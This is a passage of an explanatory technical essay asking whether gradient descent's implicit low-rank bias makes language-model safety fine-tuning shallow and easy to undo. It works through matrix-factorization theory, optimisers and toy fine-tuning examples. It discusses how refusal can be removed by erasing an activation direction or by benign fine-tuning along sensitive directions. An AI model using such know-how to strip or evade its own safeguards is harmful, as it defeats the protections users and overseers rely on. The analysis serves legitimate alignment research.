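# Does the low-rank bias of gradient descent make safety fine-tuning shallow and easy to undo?

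## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do it after the model has learned language, facts and skills from a very large body of text. A little further training can undo it and bring back the harmful answers, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives maths tutoring as an example.

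One proposed explanation for why safety fine-tuning might be easy to undo is the training algorithm. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, tends to find solutions that are mathematically simple: they use few independent directions (low rank) or lie close to where training began (minimum norm). If refusal is learned in that form, a small change may be enough to remove it. This explanation combines several claims that can be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

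### From base model to aligned model

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a harmful question, it continues with likely text, which may well be an answer. Developers usually turn a base model into an aligned model through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this sequence.

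In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. For safety, the pair is a harmful request and a refusal. Preference training uses two responses to each prompt, one better than the other. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

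Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response (the refusal), and $y^-$ is the rejected one (the harmful answer). $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a strength setting. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the refusal more than that of the harmful answer, both measured relative to the frozen copy.

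In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. This stage doesn't have to involve safety. For example, the OLMo 2 recipe described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints as prompts, and a rule-based checker scores the answers.

Safety data are a small part of the mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the OLMo 3 figures of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Two of the safety datasets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, together supply about 60,000 of the examples and 14,000 of the pairs. Even so, SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and the later stages reversed some of it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the model after each stage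 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the Instruct version did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. The rate rose after DPO, then fell partway back after reinforcement learning to finish at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model internally. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which a task is unsafe only when combined with certain objects ("design" is unsafe with "bomb" but not with "cycle"), and ran parallel checks on Llama models. Safety training split the network's internal states into separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs. The change to the weights acted strongly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe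 ones. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training added a switch to the model and left its abilities in place.

### Weights, activations and rank

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the activation vector. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one such vector into another. A stage of training changes the matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, and $\Delta W$ is the weight update. Real updates have thousands of rows and columns, but two of each are enough to show what rank means:

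$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps the vector (1, 1) to (2, 2), which is twice as long, and (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth as long. These two input-output patterns make up the whole matrix. They are its singular directions, and their strengths, 2 and 0.2, are its singular values. Every matrix can be split into patterns like these, though the output generally points in a different direction from the input.

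Rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength, so this matrix has rank 2, even though one pattern is ten times as strong as the other. Stable rank is often more useful because it takes those strengths into account. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, which here is (4 + 0.04)/4 = 1.01.

Now suppose harmful requests produce activations along (1, 1). Drop the weak pattern, keep only

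$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the update treats harmful requests exactly as before. Its recovery rank is therefore 1, where recovery rank means the fewest top singular directions of an update that reproduce the aligned model's safety score. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, who use this measure, call it "effective rank", a name that other papers give to different quantities.

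### Three meanings of "shallow"

People who call safety training shallow may mean that it changes a model's weights along only a few directions. Perin and colleagues use this sense when they define a "safety subspace" as the span of the top singular directions of the alignment update.

They may also mean that the aligned model's weights barely differ from the base model's. This is usually true. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of eight models. In six of them, the average change to a block of layers is less than 5% of the size of the block's weights. The averages range from 0.6% for Mistral v0.3 to between 11% and 16% for the Llama 3.2 models. These figures cover everything the models learned in post-training, not only refusal. In the same comparison, post-training changed all 291 weight tensors in Llama 3.1 8B, so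 a small change can still be spread across the whole model.

Using few directions can conflict with moving a short distance. Suppose the training data require the top-left and bottom-right entries of a 2×2 matrix to rise by 1 and leave the other two entries free. The smallest change does not alter the free entries. It has rank 2 and size 1.41, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding 1 to all four entries lowers the rank to 1 but increases the size to 2. An algorithm that minimizes distance and one that minimizes rank would reach different solutions here, so "low-rank or minimum-norm bias" names two different hypotheses.

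The remaining meaning of "shallow" concerns the model's output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls alignment shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, enough to start a refusal. The rank or size of an update doesn't tell us whether alignment is shallow in this sense.

### Three things that can be low-rank

"Low-rank" would most naturally refer to the weight update, but much of the evidence people cite for low-rank safety comes from activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that in 13 chat models, erasing one direction from the activations stops the model from refusing. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training shifts the activations of a Llama 3 model and found that the shift was approximately low-rank, with one dominant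 direction and several smaller ones.

A low-rank shift in activations does not imply a low-rank update. For example, an update that doubles every vector has full rank. But if every harmful request produces an activation along (1, 1), the shift on those requests also lies along (1, 1), and anyone who looks only at those activations will see a single direction.

Then there is sensitivity: which changes to the weights would damage safety, whether or not any training has made them. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's outputs. String all the weight changes together into one long vector $\Delta\theta$. For small changes, Springer and colleagues show, the damage to safe behaviour is approximately

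$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

If $F$ has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, a few directions are dangerous and the rest hardly matter. This pattern depends on the model's current weights and can exist before any safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions in their baseline checkpoint, before they had applied any safety training to it.

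The three are related. For example, Springer and colleagues prove that when the gradients from safety data concentrate in a few activation directions, the Fisher matrix is also low-rank. But evidence about one of the three counts as evidence about another only if there is an argument connecting them.

### The five links

With these terms in hand, the explanation becomes a chain:

1. When many solutions fit the training data, gradient descent tends to reach one of low rank.
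2. It still does so when training starts from a pretrained model.
3. Safety updates are therefore low-rank.
4. Behaviour that sits in few directions is easy to undo.
5. Spreading that behaviour over more directions would make it last.

One link can fail while others hold. For example, safety updates might be low-rank for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. Links 4 and 5 could then still be useful as practical advice, even though the theory would not support them.

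**Gradient descent and low rank.** For a matrix that acts once on each example, the gradient from one example is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank 1, and a batch of $B$ examples gives a step of rank at most $B$. But many low-rank steps can add up to a high-rank matrix. *The Secret Low Rank Bias of Regularized SGD* (2026), an explainer on work by Galanti, Siegel, Gupte and Poggio, therefore also relies on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step so that the contributions of old steps fade. The limit on each step's rank is looser in a language model, because its matrices act on every token and each token can add one to the rank. Proofs that cover networks like the ones in use would support Link 1, as would experiments in which changing the supposed cause, such as batch size or weight decay, changes the rank while the data stay fixed. Evidence against it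 would be realistic networks that end up with a higher-rank solution when a low-rank one is available.

The weight-decay argument applies to a matrix whose starting values have decayed away, and fine-tuning is too short for that. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps of the explainer's update rule shrink the pretrained weights by about 0.2%. The argument is also about the rank of $W$, while the claim needs a result about the rank of $\Delta W$. To confirm link 2, someone would have to show that ordinary fine-tuning, with no limit imposed on its rank, reaches an update of lower rank than the nearest solution has. If fine-tuning goes to the nearest solution whatever its rank, link 2 fails.

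The claim requires safety updates to be low-rank, and "low" needs a comparison. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) calls for comparing the update with a random matrix of the same shape and with a matched fine-tune on data with no alignment content. The second comparison also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment mostly teaches a style of answering. A low recovery rank would be more direct evidence, since it ties the update's directions to refusal itself.

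For the claim to hold, safety updates must be low-rank because of gradient descent's bias, not just because refusal is a simple task. Refusals are all much alike, and Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, treat refusing as little more than a yes-or-no decision. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different safety examples may push a model in almost the same direction. A task this simple could produce a low-rank update under any optimiser. Separating the two causes would require testing different optimisers on the same data, or more varied safety data with the same optimiser.

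**An update with few directions is easy to undo.** Perin and colleagues combine this claim with link 3 in one hypothesis, that fine-tuning degrades safety by counteracting the top directions of the alignment update. Low rank makes the cancelling change simple to describe, but hardly any smaller. In the 2×2 example, cancelling the strong pattern takes a change of size 2, and the whole update has size 2.01. Low rank also makes the safety directions easy to miss. Springer and colleagues calculate that if safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, a random change puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into them, which is a tiny fraction for a large model. On this reasoning alone, concentrated safety should survive harmless fine-tuning very well. But they argue that real fine-tuning is not random, and that the curvature of the new task's loss can bend training into the sensitive directions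 even when it starts at right angles to them.

So link 4 needs evidence about what fine-tuning does to those directions. The link would be confirmed if the loss of safety tracked movement along them, restoring them restored refusal, and shielding them during fine-tuning prevented the loss. It would be in doubt if safety collapsed while the directions stayed intact, or if other skills with equally concentrated updates survived the same fine-tuning. A rival account that predicts the collapse without relying on rank would also weaken it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes one, in which the speed of reversal depends on how narrow the model's distribution of answers is.

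The clean test of link 5 takes two models with the same safety data and the same refusal rate, one with refusal in few directions and one with it in many, and gives both the same fine-tuning attack. If link 5 is right, the second model should keep refusing for longer. The safety updates have to be equal in size, because a larger update may last longer whatever its rank. If concentrating refusal further made it more durable, that would count against link 5. The method that gives *LoX* its name tries to make refusal more durable in this way. Perin and colleagues take the top directions of the safety update and add more of them to the aligned model, which strengthens the few directions already in use without adding new ones.

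## Why does gradient descent favour low-rank solutions, and in which networks?

Most of the theory behind link 1, gradient descent's tendency towards low rank, studies matrix completion, the task of filling the gaps in a table of numbers. Film ratings are a common case: each row is a viewer, each column is a film, and most viewers have rated only a few films. If $M$ is the full table and $\Omega$ is the set of positions with known values, training minimises

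$$\ell(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(W_{ij}-M_{ij})^2$$

The unknown entries don't appear in this loss, so any numbers there fit equally well. Real tables often have roughly low rank, because a few tastes account for most of the ratings. An algorithm that reaches low-rank solutions can therefore guess the missing ratings well.

Gradient descent on the entries of $W$ itself does not favour low-rank solutions. The gradient for an unknown entry is zero, so an unknown entry that starts at zero stays at zero. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version: if gradient descent on $W$ starts at zero and fits the data, it ends at the fitting matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries. With this minimum-norm bias, the completed table may well have high rank.

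The low-rank bias appears when $W$ is a product of $N$ matrices,

$$W = W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1$$

and training adjusts the factors. This is a deep linear network with $N$ layers. The factors are large enough for the product to equal any matrix, so the set-up puts no limit on rank.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the two-factor case on a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, but they supplied only 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of entries. Gradient descent still came close to the true matrix when it started near zero and took small steps.

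The solutions also had a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Minimising the nuclear norm tends to set many singular values to exactly zero, so people often use it in place of rank, which is hard to minimise directly. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the step size and starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent on the factors reaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order, but most sets of known entries don't meet that condition.

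*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to any number of factors, which implies that depth makes no difference in the commuting case. In the paper's experiments on 100×100 matrices of rank 5 with few known entries, however, three or four factors recovered the missing values much more accurately than two. This suggests that the commuting case is not typical.

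They then compared the results with the true minimum of the nuclear norm. When many entries were known, every depth reached that minimum, but there it coincides with the original low-rank matrix, so the comparison can't separate one bias from the other. With few known entries, the factorizations ended at matrices with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank, and more so at depth 3 than at depth 2. (Effective rank in these experiments is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, a smooth count of the directions in use.)

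### Why large singular values grow first

To explain the effect of depth, Arora and colleagues followed each singular value through training. They used gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assumed that neighbouring factors start out balanced, with the same singular values and matching directions. Small random starts come close to this. Each singular value $\sigma$ of the product then changes at the rate

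$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\,g, \qquad g = -u^{\top}\nabla\ell(W)\,v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the output and input directions for $\sigma$, and $g$ is how fast the loss would fall if $\sigma$ grew.

The multiplier in front of $g$ comes from the chain rule. Take two factors and a single direction, so that $\sigma = pq$. The gradient for $p$ contains $q$, and the gradient for $q$ contains $p$, which gives

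$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = q\cdot qg + p\cdot pg = (p^2+q^2)\,g = 2\sigma g \quad\text{when } p=q$$

Both factors grow slowly while they are near zero, because the gradient of each is scaled by the other. Once one has grown, the other can grow faster. With one factor ($N=1$), the multiplier is 1 regardless of the size of $\sigma$.

Now suppose that all of $M$ is known, so the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert W-M\rVert^2$, and that $M$ has singular values 4 and 1. Use two factors, and let both singular values of $W$ start at 0.001 in the directions of $M$. The pull on each value is its target $\mu$ minus its current size, so $d\sigma/dt = 2\sigma(\mu-\sigma)$. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the solution for a start of size $\alpha$:

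$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha + (\mu-\alpha)e^{-2\mu t}}$$

The value with target 4 gets halfway to its target at time 1.04, while the value with target 1 takes until 3.45. At time 2 they are about 4.00 and 0.05, so $W$ is nearly rank one even though $M$ has rank 2. This happens because the two values grow exponentially early on, like $e^{8t}$ and $e^{2t}$, which turns a fourfold difference between the targets into a much larger difference between the values.

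If both values start at 0.5 instead, the smaller one is halfway to its target before training begins. At time 2 the values are 4.00 and 0.98, so the delay between them has mostly vanished. The low-rank bias therefore depends on starting from small values. The table repeats the calculation for one, two and three factors and gives the smaller value when the larger one reaches 3.9.

| Factors | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.5 |
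|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.72 |

The starting size needed to produce the low-rank bias depends on depth. With two factors, the wait before a value takes off grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so widening the gap much further requires an extremely small starting size. With three factors, the wait is roughly $\alpha^{-1/3}/\mu$, so a starting size a thousand times smaller makes it ten times longer. Li and colleagues prove a general form of this result and conclude that deeper factorizations are more likely to show the bias at starting sizes used in practice. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that shrinking the starting size further changed their two-factor results but had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4.

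For a single measurement, Arora and colleagues also derive the smaller singular value as a function of the larger. With one factor, the two grow in proportion. With two, the smaller grows as a fractional power of the larger. With three or more, the smaller levels off while the larger keeps growing.

### A passing phase or a final result?

The low rank in the worked example doesn't last, because $M$ is the only matrix with zero loss and so the smaller value eventually reaches 1. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2021) that the same pattern occurs in ordinary gradient descent, with finite steps and two or more factors. They ran a simulation with a 200×200 matrix whose nonzero eigenvalues were 10, 5 and 1. Their measure of effective rank, the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, fell to 1 and then rose in steps, pausing near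 the levels of the best rank-1, rank-2 and rank-3 approximations (1, 1.5 and 1.6). Training therefore gives a matrix of lower rank than $M$ only if it stops early, on one of the first plateaus.

When some of the matrix's entries are missing, the solution can stay low-rank throughout training. If the first few directions are enough to fit every known entry, the loss and its gradient fall to zero, so the remaining directions never grow.

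Li and colleagues describe this process as an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. It runs gradient descent at rank 1 until progress stops. If the loss is still above its minimum, it adds one tiny column to the factor, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and continues at rank 2, then rank 3, until the fit is perfect. They prove that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows the first phase of this algorithm, provided that one direction initially grows faster than all the others. If the first phase ends at a rank-1 matrix that fits, gradient flow ends there too. The match in later phases depends on further technical assumptions. In simulations on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, the path of gradient descent moved closer to the algorithm's as the initialization shrank.

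The greedy account disproves the nuclear-norm conjecture. Li and colleagues use this symmetric matrix, with question marks for unknown entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & 100 \\ ? & ? & 100 & ? \\ 1 & 100 & ? & ? \\ 100 & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

The completion with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. There is also a rank-1 completion, but several of its filled-in entries are 10,000 and its nuclear norm is 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to the rank-1 completion.

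That leaves open whether some other norm could describe the bias. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, rule this out with a smaller puzzle, in which only $x$ is unknown:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every completion has determinant −1, so its rank is 2 and its two singular values multiply to 1. At $x=0$ both equal 1, and the standard norms, including the nuclear and Frobenius norms, are smallest. As $x$ increases, one singular value grows and the other shrinks, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

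With two or more factors, a singular value can't cross zero during gradient flow, so the determinant of $W$ keeps its initial sign. For the half of random starts where the determinant is positive, $W$ has to approach matrices of determinant −1 while its own determinant stays above zero, which is possible only if $x$ grows to infinity. For example, when the bottom-right entry is down to 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are close to 1, $x$ must already exceed about 100. Every norm therefore grows without limit as the loss falls to zero, and the effective rank falls towards 1. The theorem covers only these starts, and the effect weakens as the known zero is replaced by larger numbers, but one such case is enough to show that no single norm accounts for the bias in general.

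Rank doesn't fully explain which solution gradient descent finds either. In the earlier 2×2 example, the data fix only the two diagonal entries. If every factor starts as the same small multiple of the identity matrix, as in several of these proofs, every matrix stays diagonal and training ends at the identity, which has rank 2, instead of the rank-1 matrix of all ones. A random start doesn't solve the problem. If $W = UU^{\top}$, each row of $U$ keeps its initial direction throughout training, so $W$ ends with rank 1 only if the two rows started parallel. The two known entries share no row or column, so fitting one doesn't affect the other.

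### Networks with nonlinearities

Language models have nonlinear steps between their weight matrices, and the evidence that gradient descent favours low rank in such networks is mixed. Some of it extends the results for linear networks. Razin and Cohen found in experiments that gradient descent on factorized tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) also tends towards low rank. These factorizations correspond to a certain type of nonlinear network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, without the usual softmax. On a regression task, gradient flow trained the attention heads one after another, much as it grows singular values one after another in a factorized matrix.

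The most direct evidence against link 1 concerns the ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies a two-layer network with two hidden neurons, trained on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 can fit almost any two examples exactly, with the neurons' weights pointing in opposite directions and each neuron responding to one example. But if the inputs are between 90 and 180 degrees apart and the targets are linearly independent, then whenever gradient flow from small initial weights converges to an exact fit, the first layer has rank 2. Inputs drawn at random are that far apart half the time.

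Timor and colleagues prove a bound that, for inputs 120 degrees apart, gives at least a 22% chance that the first layer ends up far from rank 1 by any reasonable measure. Their simulation suggests that the real chance is high. Gradient descent therefore does not always reach a lower-rank solution when one is available, but this network has only eight weights, so we can infer little from it about large models.

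There is better support for link 1 in deeper ReLU networks. Timor and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently deep network, the solution that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest sum of squared weights has layers whose stable rank is close to 1 on average. But at the time, nobody had shown that gradient flow reaches that solution under squared-error loss. The case is stronger for binary classification with a logistic-type loss. Earlier theory shows that gradient flow then tends towards a maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes as widely as possible for weights of a given size. In deep networks, maximising the margin also lowers the rank.

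Language models also train with a logistic-type loss, but their data differ from ordinary classification because many different tokens can follow the same context. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses gradient descent on the last layer when all earlier layers are frozen. The layer learns to match the relative frequencies of the tokens that follow each context in the data. Its weights also grow without limit in a maximum-margin direction, which drives the probabilities of tokens that never follow that context towards zero. The result describes a margin and does not address rank. This is consistent with the matrix results, since a single trained layer has no second factor to create the multiplier $\sigma^{2-2/N}$.

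### Weight decay

Weight decay could fill the gap in the squared-error case, because it penalises large weights directly. It also favours low rank wherever a network multiplies two trainable matrices together. If a singular value of the product is $\sigma = pq$, the penalty $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2)$ is smallest when $p = q = \sqrt{\sigma}$, where it equals $\sigma$. Weight decay on both matrices therefore amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values.

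Attention layers contain products of this kind. In the standard design, a head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through their product, and its value and output matrices also act only through their product. Weight decay should therefore push these products towards low rank. This argument holds for nonlinear networks and large initial weights. It is exact when the weight penalty is part of the loss. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the nuclear norm is only an approximate guide to its effect.

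Galanti and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, based on weight decay and low-rank steps. In both arguments, the low rank comes from a penalty that developers choose to add, which is a weaker claim than link 1's claim about gradient descent.

### Adam and Muon

Developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers divide each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. When there is little noise, the result is close to the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about the same amount. This changes the kind of bias to expect, because the two methods lower the loss fastest under different measures of step length. For gradient descent, the length is the root of the sum of squared changes to the weights, while for the sign step it is the largest change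 to any single weight. The sign step also discards the size of the gradient, which is the source of the multiplier in Arora and colleagues' equation.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, keeps the gradient matrix's singular directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, much as taking the sign sets the size of every nonzero entry to 1. In the simplified theory, this step reduces the loss fastest among steps with the same largest singular value. If the gradient has full rank, the step does too, and every singular direction is equally strong. The argument of Galanti and colleagues depends on low-rank steps, but Muon's steps need not be dominated by a few directions even when the gradient is.

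*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) works out the consequences for two factors. Once the factors line up with the target, all their singular values grow by the same amount at each step, so the smallest targets are reached first. In the worked example with targets 4 and 1, both singular values of $W$ would rise together from 0.001 to 1. The one with target 1 would stop there, and the other would continue to 4. When the first one stops, the two would be equal and the stable rank would be 2, the maximum for a 2×2 matrix.

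Dragutinović and colleagues show that the choice of optimiser can also change the final rank. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing a 64×64 hidden layer. The task was to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, and each kind of input had its own code for the numbers. They trained the same network on the same 14 of the 49 input-output pairings, using either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, or a simplified form of Muon. Both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly. With SGD, the hidden layer ended close to rank 4, the number of directions the task requires, and the network was also correct on the pairings it had never seen. With simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher and the network failed on the unseen pairings.

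In a related test with a nonlinear image classifier, every training picture contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel, and either one was enough to determine the label. SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer, whereas Muon learned both cues early. When the pixel was bright enough, it became the stronger cue and SGD relied on it instead, so learning the strongest pattern first is useful only if that pattern is the right one.

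*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches can make Muon learn larger singular values first again. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign in each direction is then almost random, but it averages about 0.08 in the first and 0.16 in the second. Over many steps, the movement is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so the larger singular values grow faster.

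The restored bias isn't identical to that of gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz work out the difference for diagonal linear networks, in which each output coefficient $\theta_j$ is a product of $L$ single weights. From a very small balanced start, noisy sign descent reaches the fitting solution with the smallest

$$\sum_j |\theta_j|^{1+1/L}$$

The exponent is 3/2 for two layers and approaches 1 as layers are added. Gradient descent on two layers gives an exponent of 1, which favours exact zeros more strongly than 3/2 does. In an experiment with 20 layers and a target with five nonzero coefficients, training with small batches recovered the target. Full-batch sign descent also reached a low training loss, but its solution was dense and far from the target. Adam's steps resemble those of sign descent when noise is low, so this experiment is a rough guide to Adam.

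Jacobs and Burkholz also varied the batch size for transformers trained from scratch with Muon. In an image model trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried, and the effective rank of the query-key product rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a Llama language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, and by 0.3% when the learning rate was scaled up with the batch. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, the larger batch also meant a quarter as many updates, which may account for some of this small difference.

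The evidence supports the low-rank bias well for deep linear networks that gradient descent trains from small initial weights, as long as the data couple the directions. The bias is not a general law, because tiny ReLU networks and full-batch Muon are both counterexamples. It remains plausible for language models, and weight decay is the best argument for it, but none of these theorems covers a full transformer trained with AdamW. Safety training also doesn't start from small weights, because pretraining has already made them large.

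## What changes when training starts from a pretrained model?

Link 2 is the claim that gradient descent still favours low rank when it starts from pretrained weights, so that the update $\Delta W$ has low rank. In the simplest model of fine-tuning, gradient descent instead makes the smallest change that fits the new data, whatever the rank of that change.

### The part of the weights that new data leave alone

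Take a model with one output, $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ holds the weights. With squared error, the gradient from one example is a multiple of that example's input, so every step adds some combination of the training inputs to $w$. If fine-tuning starts at $w_0$ and uses inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it can only reach weights of the form

$$w = w_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$$

Directions at right angles to all the inputs therefore keep their pretrained weights. Write $P_\parallel$ for the projection onto the span of the inputs and $P_\perp$ for the projection onto everything else. If training reaches zero error, and $w^*$ is any set of weights that fits the new data, the final weights are

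$$w_\infty = P_\perp w_0 + P_\parallel w^*$$

*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) gives a short proof of this result, which others had established earlier.

These weights are also the closest solution to $w_0$, so the minimum-norm bias still applies, with distance measured from the pretrained weights instead of from zero. Any other solution has the form $w_\infty + v$, where $v$ is at right angles to all the inputs, because otherwise adding $v$ would change the outputs. The change $w_\infty - w_0$ lies in the span of the inputs, so by Pythagoras the other solution's squared distance from $w_0$ is larger by $\lVert v\rVert^2$.

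The argument does not depend on rank. With several outputs, the result applies to each row of the weight matrix separately. Gradient descent on the entries therefore makes the rank-2 change in the earlier 2×2 example, where the data fix only the diagonal entries. A rank-1 change would also fit the data, so Link 2 fails in this model.

### How harmless data can lower a safety response

Suppose a model has three weights, which pretraining sets to (1, 0, 0). The model is then safety-trained to give a response of 1 on the input (0, 1, 0), where it currently gives 0. The smallest change that achieves this raises the second weight by 1, so the aligned weights are (1, 1, 0).

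Suppose we now fine-tune the aligned model on a harmless example, the input (0.6, 0.8, 0) with the answer 0.6, which is what the pretrained model gave. The aligned model gives 1.4, so its output has to fall by 0.8. Because the input has length 1, the update is −0.8 times the input, or (−0.48, −0.64, 0). The new weights are (0.52, 0.36, 0), and the safety response has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

Training on a different harmless example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), does not damage the safety response. The aligned model gives 0.6 on this input. Training it to give 1 instead changes the weights to (1.24, 1, 0.32) and leaves the safety response at exactly 1. Training it to give 1.4 would move the weights as far as the harmful update did, and the safety response would still be 1.

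For an input $x$ of length 1, the response on a safety input $s$ changes by the correction to the output times the overlap $x\cdot s$. In the damaging case this is −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. Whether a given correction reduces safety therefore depends on the overlap of the data, not on the rank of the update, since with a single output every update here has rank 1. The damage is not specific to safety, since the same step also lowered the pretrained response on (1, 0, 0) from 1 to 0.52.

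Distance is a poor predictor of error on ordinary tasks too. Shachaf and colleagues trained linear models to tell two handwritten digits apart, then fine-tuned them on another pair of digits. With 15 examples, the squared distance between the old and new tasks' weights had an $R^2$ of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's error, compared with 0.89 for a bound that also accounted for the directions in which the new data vary.

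Something similar holds for a nonlinear network whose weights move so little that its output is close to a linear function of the change:

$$f(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

When training starts from a pretrained model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. Harmless training can then weaken refusal if its gradients overlap with the gradients on harmful requests, even if the two sets of prompts look unrelated. This description assumes the lazy regime, in which training barely changes the network's features, rather than the rich regime, in which training learns new ones. The small weight changes in post-training make the lazy approximation plausible for safety training but don't establish it, since a small change to many weights can still alter the features.

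The projection result also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam's sign-like steps, even a tiny overlap between the harmless input and the safety input can change the safety response a lot. For example, suppose the harmless input is (0.6, 0.001, 0.8), the required answer is 0.2, and the weights start at (1, 1, 0). Gradient descent lowers the safety response by 0.0004. Sign descent moves all three weights by the same amount and lowers the safety response by 0.29, from 1 to 0.71.

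### What depth changes

For a deep linear network with $L$ layers and one output, Shachaf and colleagues prove that the combined weights end at

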